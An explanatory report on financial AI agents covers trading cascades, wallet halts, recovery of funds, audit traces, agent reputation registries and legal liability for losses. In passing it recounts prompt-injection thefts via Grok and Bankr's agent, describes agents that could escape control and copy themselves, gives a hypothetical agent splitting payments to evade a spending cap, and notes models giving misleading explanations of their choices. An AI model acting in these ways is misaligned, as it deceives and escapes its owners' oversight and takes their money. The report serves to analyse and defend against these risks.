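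A simplified calculation shows how acceptable trades can add up to a crash. Many blockchain exchanges hold a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, and an agent sells 2,000 tokens. The pool now holds 1,002,000 tokens, so its ETH must fall to

100 × 1,000,000 / 1,002,000 ≈ 99.8

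The agent receives about 0.2 ETH and lowers the price by 0.4%. If 438 agents each make the same sale and nobody buys, the pool ends up with 1,876,000 tokens and 53.3 ETH. The price has fallen by about 72%, and the last agent receives 0.057 ETH.

Each sale could pass a check that allows 1% slippage, because the check compares the result with the price just before that sale. A loss limit on each account could make matters worse if it makes every agent sell everything after a 20% fall, because the first sales can push other accounts past their limits. A limit that stops the agent from trading doesn't add to the selling, but it leaves the owner holding the token.

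Bots caused a costly failure in March 2020 at the lending platform MakerDAO, which relied on bots called keepers to bid for collateral from liquidated loans. On 12 March, ether lost over 40% of its value, and so many people sent transactions that network fees soared. Many keepers offered fees too low to get their bids into a block. With little competition, some bidders won more than $8 million worth of ether with bids of zero. MakerDAO had to create and sell new tokens to cover the shortfall.

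The auction contracts followed their code, and a keeper that bid with its usual fee was behaving normally. The design relied on enough keepers always competing. Pausing the keepers would have made the problem worse, because the auctions needed more bids. Pausing the auctions would have helped, but it would have risked leaving bad loans open while the price of ether kept falling.

Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger to a whole market depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how diverse the agents are, how directly their decisions turn into trades, and how much infrastructure they share. The argument is theoretical, and Gong's small empirical study doesn't test most of it, but both the contest and the MakerDAO auctions fit it. Using different models may help less than it seems because, as Allen and colleagues point out, attacks written for one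 model often work on others.

Only someone with power over the whole market can directly address a cascade of selling by agents. An exchange could halt trading in a token after an extreme fall or limit how much of it agents can sell per minute. A company that runs thousands of agents could spread out their decisions and test them together before launch, since testing them one at a time would not reveal a cascade.

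### Two halts in practice

Bankr runs an AI agent that carries out trades and transfers that users request in ordinary language. The service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. On 19 May 2026, the company posted that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, that it had "temporarily locked things down", and that it would reimburse all lost funds. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the lock covered swaps, transfers and the creation of new tokens. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, the company halted transactions as a precaution after reports of compromised wallets, before it knew how many there were.

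Bankr did not give a total for the loss in its post. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, but the amount stolen may differ. Bankr promised reimbursement, but that doesn't show it has paid.

Whether Bankr's halt could stop the theft depends on how the attacker carried it out. Yu thought the attacker had used prompt injection to exploit the way Bankr's agent trusted messages from Grok, the chatbot on X. In that case, disabling the agent's transactions would stop the theft. However, one victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested that the attacker had the private keys. A thief with the keys can sign transactions without Bankr's software, so the halt might not stop them. Bankr told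 affected users to abandon their wallets and move their remaining funds to new ones created on a clean device, which was sensible under either theory and essential if the keys had leaked.

The payment card service Gnosis Pay has published a much fuller account of an attack, although the attack did not involve an AI agent. The *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the first large unauthorised transfer at 06:17 UTC on 1 June. By 08:06 the team had found the cause. That day the company took card services offline and gave the attackers' addresses to stablecoin issuers, and the operators of the bridge to its blockchain paused transfers.

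The flaw was in two safety modules of the customers' wallets, one that delays withdrawals and one that assigns permissions. To verify a signature, the modules called another contract and read the value it returned, but they did not check whether the call had succeeded. An attacker could create a contract that failed and still returned the value for "valid". The modules then accepted forged approvals, which let the attackers queue withdrawals from other people's accounts. The error had been in the code since October 2023.

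The attackers took about $1.5 million, and another $300,000 or so became inaccessible. Gnosis restored all its customers' balances at its own expense. The halt also left customers without access to their accounts. The first accounts came back on the evening of 3 June, and 99% of users had full service by 6 June. In the meantime, the company set up an emergency fund for people who urgently needed money. Anyone who plans to pause a payment agent should decide beforehand how the agent's owner will pay urgent bills during the pause.

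### Getting the money back

The issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value such as one dollar, can often freeze it at a particular address even after a blockchain transaction is final. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue USDC and USDT, do this in response to sanctions requests. But freezing the tokens doesn't return them to their owner, and an issuer has no duty to act on every report of a mistaken payment. A thief can also swap the stablecoins for ether before the issuer responds. About 43% of what the Gnosis Pay attackers took was GNO, a token that no stablecoin issuer could freeze.

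An owner can ask a recipient to send the money back, but the blockchain has no way to compel them to do so. On 4 May 2026, two weeks before Bankr's 14-wallet breach, someone used a Morse code message to trick Grok and Bankr's agent into transferring 3 billion tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to a headline listed in ThreatCluster's *Bankr* (2026), the person later returned the funds and deleted their account. By contrast, the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens quickly sold them.

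The operators of a whole network occasionally intervene. SlowMist records that thieves took about $1.3 million from 1,404 wallets on the Qubic blockchain because wallet software had generated predictable secret numbers. Operators halted the network and froze most of the funds. Enough of the people who run the network must agree to such a halt, and it interrupts everyone else's payments.

Ethereum's community went further in 2016, when it reversed a theft. A thief had exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund governed by a smart contract, and moved about 3.6 million ETH into a copy of the fund. The fund's rules prevented withdrawals from the copy for several weeks, which gave the community time to debate. In July, most of the community adopted software that transferred the ether to a contract for refunds. Marino and Juels call this kind of reversal a rollback. It overrode the result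 of valid transactions without erasing the old blocks. People who objected kept running the original version, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

The refund depended on the rule that delayed withdrawals, and on a theft so large that most of the network, which was much smaller then, agreed to change its software. An owner who loses $450,000 to an agent's mistake can't expect the same response.

Companies sometimes cover the loss. Nominis' *Monthly Report* (2026) counts about $62.2 million taken in eleven major incidents in June 2026. It adds that projects or friendly hackers recovered a significant part, or that the affected projects destroyed the stolen tokens or repaid users. Users therefore lost less than the total suggests. However, reimbursement moves the loss to the company, which must be willing and able to pay. An owner who runs their own agent may have no such company to turn to.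 Who must pay after a halt is a separate legal question.

None of these remedies is reliable enough to justify a looser spending limit. Acting quickly is still worthwhile, because a report sent within minutes may reach an issuer while the money is still in a token that the issuer can freeze.

### Agents that nobody can stop

All of these tools require someone with the power to use them. Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". A developer could build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself to other computers. To keep running, such an agent would need control of its own private keys, a way to pay for computing, and servers that no single company could switch off.

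Some developers want at least part of this for reasons unrelated to causing harm. If an agent manages other people's money, an operator who can change the agent can also steal from its users, or give in to pressure to exclude some of them. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed experts, founders and developers who work on such agents, and describe removing this central control as part of the agents' appeal. An agent inside secure hardware can hold its own keys, and its users don't have to trust whoever created it.

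According to the same study, a serious problem with this arrangement is that language models still make things up, and the protection against dishonest operators also prevents honest ones from correcting mistakes.

Marino and Juels fear that blockchains could make an agent's actions hard to stop or reverse, and that anonymous accounts could make it hard to trace the agent or even to discover that a program is behind a scam. They also fear that contracts that pay automatically could help an agent hire people, who wouldn't need to trust it or know what it is. Some might knowingly commit crimes for it, and others might sell it computing power in good faith.

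Marino and Juels also consider objections to their view. Criminals have used cryptocurrency for years without AI, so the harms may be old ones committed with new software. Better training may make agents safer. Most agents will also need to deal with exchanges, stablecoin issuers or sellers at some point, and these businesses can refuse to serve them. Marino and Juels reply that agents add something new because they can operate in large numbers, make errors and pursue goals that nobody gave them.

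How soon such an agent could exist is uncertain. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider it possible that agents will soon earn enough to sustain and extend their own operation. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could create a working copy of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they could not complete the whole copying process on outside computers, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. Those tests used older models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

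Marino and Juels suggest testing models for harmful behaviour on blockchains before release, requiring a human signature on some transactions, making some transactions reversible, and putting an off switch in contracts that agents create. All of these need the developer or the platform to cooperate, and someone who wants an unstoppable agent will leave out the off switch. Exchanges, wallet companies and stablecoin issuers can act without the developer's help by watching for suspicious accounts and demanding proof that a person approved an unusual payment.

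Marino and Juels also want these restrictions to apply narrowly to AI agents, so that other blockchain users will accept them. But they argue that agents' transactions are hard to tell apart from people's. A rule aimed only at agents would therefore miss many of them, and catching them all would require a rule that burdens everyone.

For an agent that honest developers control, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. The developers could give several independent people the power to pause the agent, require most of them to sign, make each pause expire after a few days, and give them no power to move money. They could then stop a faulty agent, but an operator couldn't use the pause to steal. This wouldn't satisfy people who object to any interference, since the signers could keep renewing the pause. It also wouldn't help against an agent whose creator wants it to be unstoppable. Allen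 and colleagues leave open how to shut down an agent on infrastructure where nobody has the authority to intervene.

### The EU's requirement for a way to stop

Since September 2025, Article 36 of the EU's Data Act has required a stopping mechanism for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the article binds sellers of applications that use such contracts and businesses that deploy them for others. They must provide a safe way to terminate or interrupt the contract, control who can access it, keep its code and transaction data, and make sure that it matches the underlying agreement.

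The article would cover a contract that releases data from a factory's machines to a repair company under an agreed licence. It would not cover Bob's payment to Alice or an ordinary lending platform, because neither carries out a data-sharing agreement. The article is therefore more useful as a model for a wider rule than as protection for people whose agents handle money.

These requirements may also disappear, because the European Commission has proposed removing them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The legislative tracker BILL lists Article 36 as deleted in the proposal. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, Kennedys instead described the change as replacing the direct obligation with a link to technical standards, and expected it to pass.

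In June 2026, a draft opinion from the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) warned that deleting the rules could remove important minimum safeguards. The draft accepted that the rules create legal uncertainty and heavy compliance costs, but it favoured keeping basic requirements for security, control and auditing.

EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with Parliament would begin only after Parliament had agreed its own position. The deletion was therefore still a proposal, and businesses covered by Article 36 still had to provide a way to stop their contracts.

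## Keeping records that explain a decision

An owner who has stopped a faulty agent still needs to find out what went wrong. For each transaction, the blockchain permanently records the signing account, the contract function it called and the result.

The blockchain does not record the owner's mandate, the prices and web pages the agent read, the model that chose the action, the alternatives, or the person behind the account. It also does not record trades the agent should have made but didn't. Gong argues that a market needs records showing who authorised an action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived. The owner's software has to save this information at the time, because a web page may change the next day and a company may retire the model.

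### What to save

Suppose Bob keeps 20,000 USDC in a trading wallet and gives his agent this mandate: "Buy WETH when it falls 5% in a day, but keep at least half my money in USDC." On Tuesday the agent swaps 15,000 USDC for 6 WETH. On Wednesday WETH falls from $2,500 to $2,000, and Bob loses $3,000, ignoring fees.

To explain the loss, he needs a trace, a linked record running from the mandate through the model's output to the result on the blockchain:

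| Field | What to save | Entry for Bob's swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The exact text and settings in force, with a version number | The sentence above, last changed on Monday |
| Caller | Who or what started the request, and with which credential | The agent's five-minute schedule |
| Evidence | Every price, balance and document, with its source and time | A WETH price, its 24-hour change and a balance of 20,000 USDC |
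| Model and prompt | The model's version and settings, and the full prompt | The prompt as sent, including stored memories |
| Output | The whole reply, with the proposed action and stated reason | "Buy WETH with 15,000 USDC" |
| Alternatives | Other quotes or plans the software considered | Quotes from two other exchanges |
| Policy check | The version of the rules, the values tested and the decision | Approved |
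| Refusals and retries | Blocked requests, repeated attempts and human approvals | None |
| Result | The signed transaction, its hash and the balances afterwards | 5,000 USDC and 6 WETH |

The trace from DX Terminal Pro, the trading contest on Base, contains most of these fields. Barton and colleagues linked the owner's settings, prompt, reply, policy check, portfolio and blockchain outcome for each of 7.5 million model calls. The owners' settings were also on the blockchain, so there was little room to dispute which instructions were in force.

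The caller field matters because a person and a program can use the same wallet. In the system Yin built, scheduled agents call the same interface as their owner but use a separate credential with limited permissions. A log that includes the credential can show whether Bob or his software requested a swap.

The alternatives field is the hardest to fill. Software can save the quotes it gave the model, but if the model writes the list of rejected options itself, that list is only the model's account of its choice.

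*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on information absent from every relevant log entry, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed it, however long the log is. Bob's rule depends on the price change over a day. If one exchange showed a fall of 4.9% and another 5.2%, and the trace doesn't record which exchange the agent got its price from, Bob can't tell whether the agent was allowed to buy.

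Refusals and retries belong in the log for a similar reason. Suppose a wallet refuses a $150 payment because of a $100 cap, and the agent then sends two payments of $75. If the refusal isn't recorded, the log contains two ordinary payments and no sign that the agent got around the cap.

The log also needs protection from later editing. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the links after it. A signed log lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

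An operator who controls a hash-chained log could still rewrite the whole chain. Regularly publishing the latest fingerprint on a blockchain would expose this. None of these methods ensures that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In the researchers' tests, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

### Proving that a policy check took place

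Algithami proposes a standard document, the Policy Decision Record, to prove that a policy check took place before signing. It would work as follows:

1. The agent writes a request in a standard format, stating which assets it will spend, the least it will accept in return, and a deadline.
2. The policy engine, the software that applies the rules, approves or rejects the request and signs a record of its decision. The record names the engine, the owner's account and the intended signer. It also includes the time of issue, an expiry time, a hash of the request and any tighter limits.
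3. The signer verifies the engine's signature, its own name, the expiry time and the hash. It applies the tighter limits and signs the transaction only if everything passes.

The hash prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless request and then substituting a different request. Naming the signer prevents the agent from using the approval with another signer.

This is a proposal, not a standard in use. Its minimal list of fields identifies the engine but not the version of the rules, so a signed approval of Bob's 15,000 USDC swap would prove that the check ran, but not whether it included his rule about keeping half in USDC. The hash covers the request but not the transaction that other software later builds from it. A trace needs to include the rules and the final transaction as well.

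### Finding the cause of Bob's loss

Bob can start by calculating how much he would have lost if the agent had followed his mandate. It could have spent at most 10,000 USDC, which would have bought 4 WETH and lost $2,000. The market therefore caused $2,000 of the loss, and exceeding the limit caused the other $1,000. This assumes that WETH really had fallen 5% before the purchase. If the saved price data show a fall of only 3%, the agent should not have bought, and the whole $3,000 resulted from a mistaken trade.

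The extra $1,000 could have several causes. Bob might have mistyped the mandate on Monday, so that the version in force on Tuesday said "a quarter" instead of "half". In that case, the agent correctly followed a bad instruction.

If "half" appeared in both the mandate and the prompt, and the prompt included the right balance, the model erred when it proposed spending 15,000 USDC. The policy check may still have worked as designed, perhaps enforcing only a cap of 15,000 USDC per trade because nobody had turned Bob's other limit into code.

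If the rules did include that limit, the policy check also failed. The trace might show that the check tested the trade against an old balance of 30,000 USDC, half of which is 15,000. If the prompt contained the same wrong balance, the model's reasoning was correct but its data was wrong, and the fault lies in the software that supplied the balance.

Bob can also rerun the saved prompt, if the model is still available. An error in 95 of 100 runs would suggest a problem with the prompt or a consistent weakness in the model, while an error in only one would suggest a rare slip.

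A trace is even more useful when an agent fails to trade, because the blockchain then records nothing. Barton and colleagues list possible reasons for a missed trade, including model confusion, contradictory instructions, an impossible risk setting, outdated memory and a request that the policy check rightly rejected.

### Identifying other agents

Bob's trace identifies his own agent, but his agent may buy services from agents he knows nothing about. *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard, describes three public registries that would help him learn about them. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that links to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry collects the scores that clients give agents. The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work, which can include proofs of which model ran.

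The identity and reputation contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base by 13 May. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 53% did not link to a file. The researchers found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains.

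A forum analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of roughly 34,000 registered agents had no clients. Registration counts are therefore a poor measure of how many agents are doing business.

A registry number doesn't identify a legal person. Anyone with a blockchain account can register an agent, and the owner can transfer the identity token. The registry clears the agent's payment address after a transfer, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer can acquire a good reputation along with the token. The owner can also change the linked file or run a different model under the same number.

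Bob's trace should therefore include the other agent's number, its owner's address and a copy of its file as it stood at the time of the deal. Linking that address to a person or company requires outside evidence, such as a signed contract or an exchange's customer records.

### What a reputation score is worth

A good feedback score doesn't prove that an agent behaved well. *AgentValve* (2026), using data from Xiong and colleagues, reports that more than 98% of the feedback records on each of three blockchains contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. The median cost of submitting feedback was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

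One false score can also determine an agent's average. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can move the mean to any target τ by submitting a rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could reduce that mean to zero by submitting a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9). The contract would accept this rating because it has almost no limits on values. Developers designed it that way so that the same field could hold star ratings, response times or revenue in dollars. A simple average of such different quantities is meaningless even without an attack.

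The standard warns against averaging everyone's feedback and expects users to select reviewers they trust. That would block the attack if users had a reliable way to choose. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparently coordinated accounts. Removing their feedback left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with no valid feedback. Some flagged accounts may be genuine, but until there is better evidence, Bob's agent should not treat a seller's high score as a reason to increase a spending limit.

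### When the stated reason is misleading

Even a complete trace may not show why a model made a choice. Barton and colleagues describe MEMEbench, a test that reconstructed trading situations and rotated 383 token names among them over 18,560 model calls. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, but their explanations cited market data. An owner who read only the explanations would have investigated the market data instead of the names.

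A model can also work out part of a decision without writing the reasoning down, so even an accurate explanation may be incomplete.

Written reasons are still worth saving. They exposed the invented trading rules in DX Terminal Pro, for example. But the owner should treat them as clues and test them by changing one input at a time. If Bob changes only a token's name and gets a different decision over many runs, the name affected the choice, whatever the written reason was.

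### What a public record gives away

The evidence that explains a decision can also harm the owner if it becomes public. In DX Terminal Pro, owners had accepted as part of the experiment that anyone could inspect their settings and active strategies. A rival who reads "Sell half my FEET if it falls 20%" could try to push the price down far enough to trigger the sale, then buy the tokens cheaply.

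A trace of Bob's payment to Alice would include his address, photographs of his home and her invoice. If he put these on a blockchain, he could not delete them. He could instead keep the trace private and publish only its hash, which would let him prove later that he had not altered the trace. The software should add a long random number before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could guess a short record, such as "Pay Alice $8,000", and confirm the guess by hashing it.

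### The CoinAlg Bind

Secrecy is a harder problem when one agent invests for many people. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) studies collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, which are trading strategies that a group of investors shares. Rivals can predict a strategy's trades and profit from them if it is public, and insiders can do the same if it is private. The researchers call this dilemma the CoinAlg Bind.

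They measure privacy by the average difference between the trades the public expects and the trades the algorithm is likely to make. A difference of zero means the public can predict its trades as well as an insider can. They prove that if an insider can extract more money than any outsider, this difference is greater than zero. The reverse isn't always true, because some secrets have no trading value.

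A public algorithm can defend itself by setting its maximum price for a token barely above the market price, so that the purchase fails if a rival buys first and raises the price. This works against a rival it meets only once, but one it meets repeatedly can block every purchase this way until the algorithm raises its limit.

Fábrega and colleagues model this as a bargaining game. The algorithm expects a gain of s and offers the rival a share e. Ignoring fees, the payoffs are:

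| | Rival accepts | Rival blocks the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | c₁(s − e) | 0 |
| Rival | c₂e | −z√e |

Here c₁, c₂ and z are positive constants. Blocking costs the rival money, so its threat to block is credible only if it has committed beforehand, for instance through a smart contract that carries out the threat automatically. With such a commitment, the rival can force the algorithm to give up a share of its gain in every round.

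To estimate the losses, the researchers simulated trades using Ethereum market data from June 2024 to July 2025. They gave the algorithm perfect knowledge of future prices and tested 3,072 combinations of assets, balances, timing and attacks. The algorithm lost profit in every combination. In one example with a starting balance of 300 ETH, a rival's sandwich trades around the algorithm's purchases and sales cut its profit by 27.6%. When the rival instead copied each trade one block earlier, it captured nearly all the profit the algorithm would have made.

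The private version was also vulnerable. In another example, an insider reduced the algorithm's profit by 17.8% after learning only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, ten blocks (about two minutes) in advance.

The two percentages come from single runs with an unrealistically good algorithm, so they don't predict what a real fund would lose. Copying a real algorithm is riskier because its forecasts may be wrong. Small trades are also much safer. In the main market tested, a sandwich attacker paid at least 0.1% of the amount traded in fees, so the attack was unprofitable when the algorithm's trade barely moved the price.

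The researchers suggest randomising trades inside secure hardware. A private algorithm would produce a range of acceptable trades with a probability for each, and a separate program with public code would choose one at random. The hardware would keep the choice secret until execution. Investors could verify that the selection was fair without seeing the strategy, and an insider who knew the strategy couldn't be sure of the next trade.

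This would make insider attacks harder but not impossible, and it might sometimes select a less profitable trade. Randomising only the timing costs less when a forecast covers a long period, but it gives only limited protection. In one of the researchers' experiments, the algorithm traded about twice a day at secret, random times, while the rest of its strategy was public. A rival who estimated the time of the next trade and bought or sold in advance still made a substantial average profit, although it had to hold the position for longer and risk a loss.

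The researchers also propose a reward for anyone who can prove a leak by predicting trades before they execute. If each trade is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, a correct prediction provides one bit of evidence. Reaching their example threshold of 128 bits would take 128 correct predictions in a row. At two trades a day, that would take 64 days, during which an insider could take a lot of money.

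In traditional finance, investor-protection laws let firms keep their strategies secret while restricting how insiders use them. An independent auditor could similarly examine an agent's private traces, but an auditor who could read them before the trades executed would become another insider. The fund should therefore release each trace to the auditor only after execution. Even then, an old trace may reveal future trades if the agent reuses the strategy.

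## Determining who is responsible for a loss

Even when a trace shows exactly why an agent sent the wrong amount, someone still has to bear the loss. Suppose Bob lets his agent buy materials for his roof. It orders $50 worth of nails from an online shop but sends $50,000 in USDC. To recover the other $49,950, Bob needs to know whether the payment legally counts as his own act, who has a duty to compensate him, and whether he can find that person and collect the money. A court could treat the payment as Bob's and still order the agent's developer to compensate him, but Bob couldn't collect if nobody could identify the developer.

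The agent itself can't pay. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), the law firm Gamma Law explains that AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States, so they cannot own property or owe damages. Responsibility has to fall on a person or a recognised organisation, and there are several candidates:

| Who | What they controlled | What could make them pay |
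|---|---|---|
| Owner | The mandate, the money in the wallet and the limits | The agent's acts usually count as the owner's |
| Agent developer | The prompt, tools and policy checks | A careless design or a false claim about the product |
| Model provider | The model's training and the warnings that come with it | A false claim, or a defect it should have fixed |
| Wallet provider | Which limits the wallet offers and whether they work | A promised limit that failed |
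| Contract developers | The code, and any power to pause or change it | A flaw they should have caught, if they owed users a duty of care |
| Token-holder governors | Votes on settings, upgrades and spending | Membership of a partnership that ran the project |
| Recipient | Whether to return the money | Keeping money that nobody owed them |

### Whose act the payment is

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, covers contracts made by software. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. If a business programs its computer to reorder goods when stock runs low, the order is the business's own. Bob therefore can't disown the payment just because he was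 asleep when his agent made it.

Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose Bob had ordered the nails himself from the shop's automated website and typed 50,000 instead of 50. If the site gave him no chance to correct the mistake, he could cancel the order, provided he reported the error promptly, returned whatever he had received, and had not benefited from it. The parties can't waive this right by agreement.

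But this right covers only an individual's own error. Under the commentary, a mistake by a person's software is a system error, which generally falls under the ordinary law of mistake. Bob therefore loses this right when he lets an agent order for him.

Another rule in section 10 could help Bob if he and the shop had agreed beforehand on a procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows such a procedure, that party can cancel the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. Bob could rely on this rule if the shop had promised to send back any order above $1,000 for confirmation and failed to do so. He could not rely on it if the shop had asked for confirmation and his agent had confirmed the wrong amount.

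UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has newer rules written with AI in mind. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

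An unexpected result is not enough to deny attribution, but attribution doesn't determine who must pay in the end. Even if the payment is Bob's act, the guide leaves him free to bring a claim against the company that supplied the system.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the owner of a malfunctioning system a way out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

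- The owner could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it.

A shop that receives an order for $50,000 worth of nails at a thousand times the normal price should know something is wrong. The second condition is harder to meet when the purchase looks ordinary. In *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*, Mavrou recounts a user's claim that an OpenClaw agent signed them up for a $2,997 course on personal branding after watching three videos by an entrepreneur. If the seller received a normal order at the normal price, it had no reason to suspect that the buyer didn't want the course.

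The first condition is a problem for anyone who uses a language model, because owners generally know that these models make mistakes. If that knowledge counted as expecting every possible mistake, Article 8 would protect almost nobody. The guide supports a narrower reading, because it describes unexpected actions as outcomes so different that the owner would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. For example, an owner may expect an agent to choose the wrong nails occasionally without expecting it to pay a thousand times the price.

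Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance what happens when an agent makes a mistake. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for such agreements, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not adopted their May draft.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

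The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how judges can apply the law of mistake to a trade that nobody reviewed. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that kept buy and sell orders available to customers. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several systems, few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

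The available price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few orders for his software to work with. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

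Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had exploited it. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The contracts could have been invalid if he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and had set the price to take advantage of this. They could also have been invalid if he had learned of a mistake later and deliberately left the program running.

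The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that Boonen had not foreseen the chain of failures. The majority accepted this and also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore breached its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

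One of the judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person. This approach is easier to apply to AI agents than the majority's test, which was for deterministic programs. Those programs always give the same output for the same input, so a judge can ask why the programmer chose that output. A judge can't ask this about Bob's agent, because nobody who built it chose to pay $50,000 for nails.

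Suppose the shop also uses an agent, and a fault causes it to offer the nails at $50,000. Bob's agent accepts, and the shop's owner learns of the sale the next morning. Bob would probably lose under the majority's approach, because nobody at the shop knew of any mistake before the sale. He would probably win under Mance's approach, because any reasonable person would recognise the price as an error.

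Bob's position is much better if the agreed price was $50 and only the payment was wrong. Under the law of unjust enrichment, people who receive money by mistake normally have to return it. B2C2 could keep its bitcoin because valid contracts entitled it to the full amount, but no contract entitles the shop to the extra $49,950. The outcome can therefore depend more on whether the error was in the order or the payment than on whether an AI made it.

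### Who has to compensate the owner

If Bob can't recover the money from the shop, he may have a claim against a company that supplied the agent or the wallet. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, summarises the state's basic negligence rule. People are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness was to blame.

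One way to judge whether someone took ordinary care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a year and one in 100,000 is a thousand times too large. The chance of such an error is about 2% a year, so P × L is 0.02 × $49,950, or about $1,000. A cap on transfers costs far less than that. A developer who sells a payment agent without one looks careless, and so does an owner who switches off a cap that came with the product.

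A careless developer may still owe Bob nothing. US courts generally restrict negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, and they tend to expect parties to a contract to rely on it. Bob would probably need to show that the developer broke a promise, made a false statement or owed him a special duty.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

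AB 316 does not give Bob a new right to compensation, so he still needs a valid claim. If he had one, and a jury put 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on Bob for leaving the wallet uncapped, the developer would owe $29,970. If Bob's agent harmed somebody else, the law would also prevent him from using its autonomy as a defense.

The developer's terms of service may reduce his claim further. Quoine's terms, for example, denied liability "under any circumstances" for delays in filling orders or failure to perform, and they let the company change the terms without notice. Clauses like these shift losses to users, and courts often enforce them between businesses. The clauses have limits, especially for consumers, and California doesn't let a contract excuse a party's own fraud. Terms can also bind the company that wrote them. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and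 the court found nothing in them that allowed Quoine to cancel B2C2's trades.

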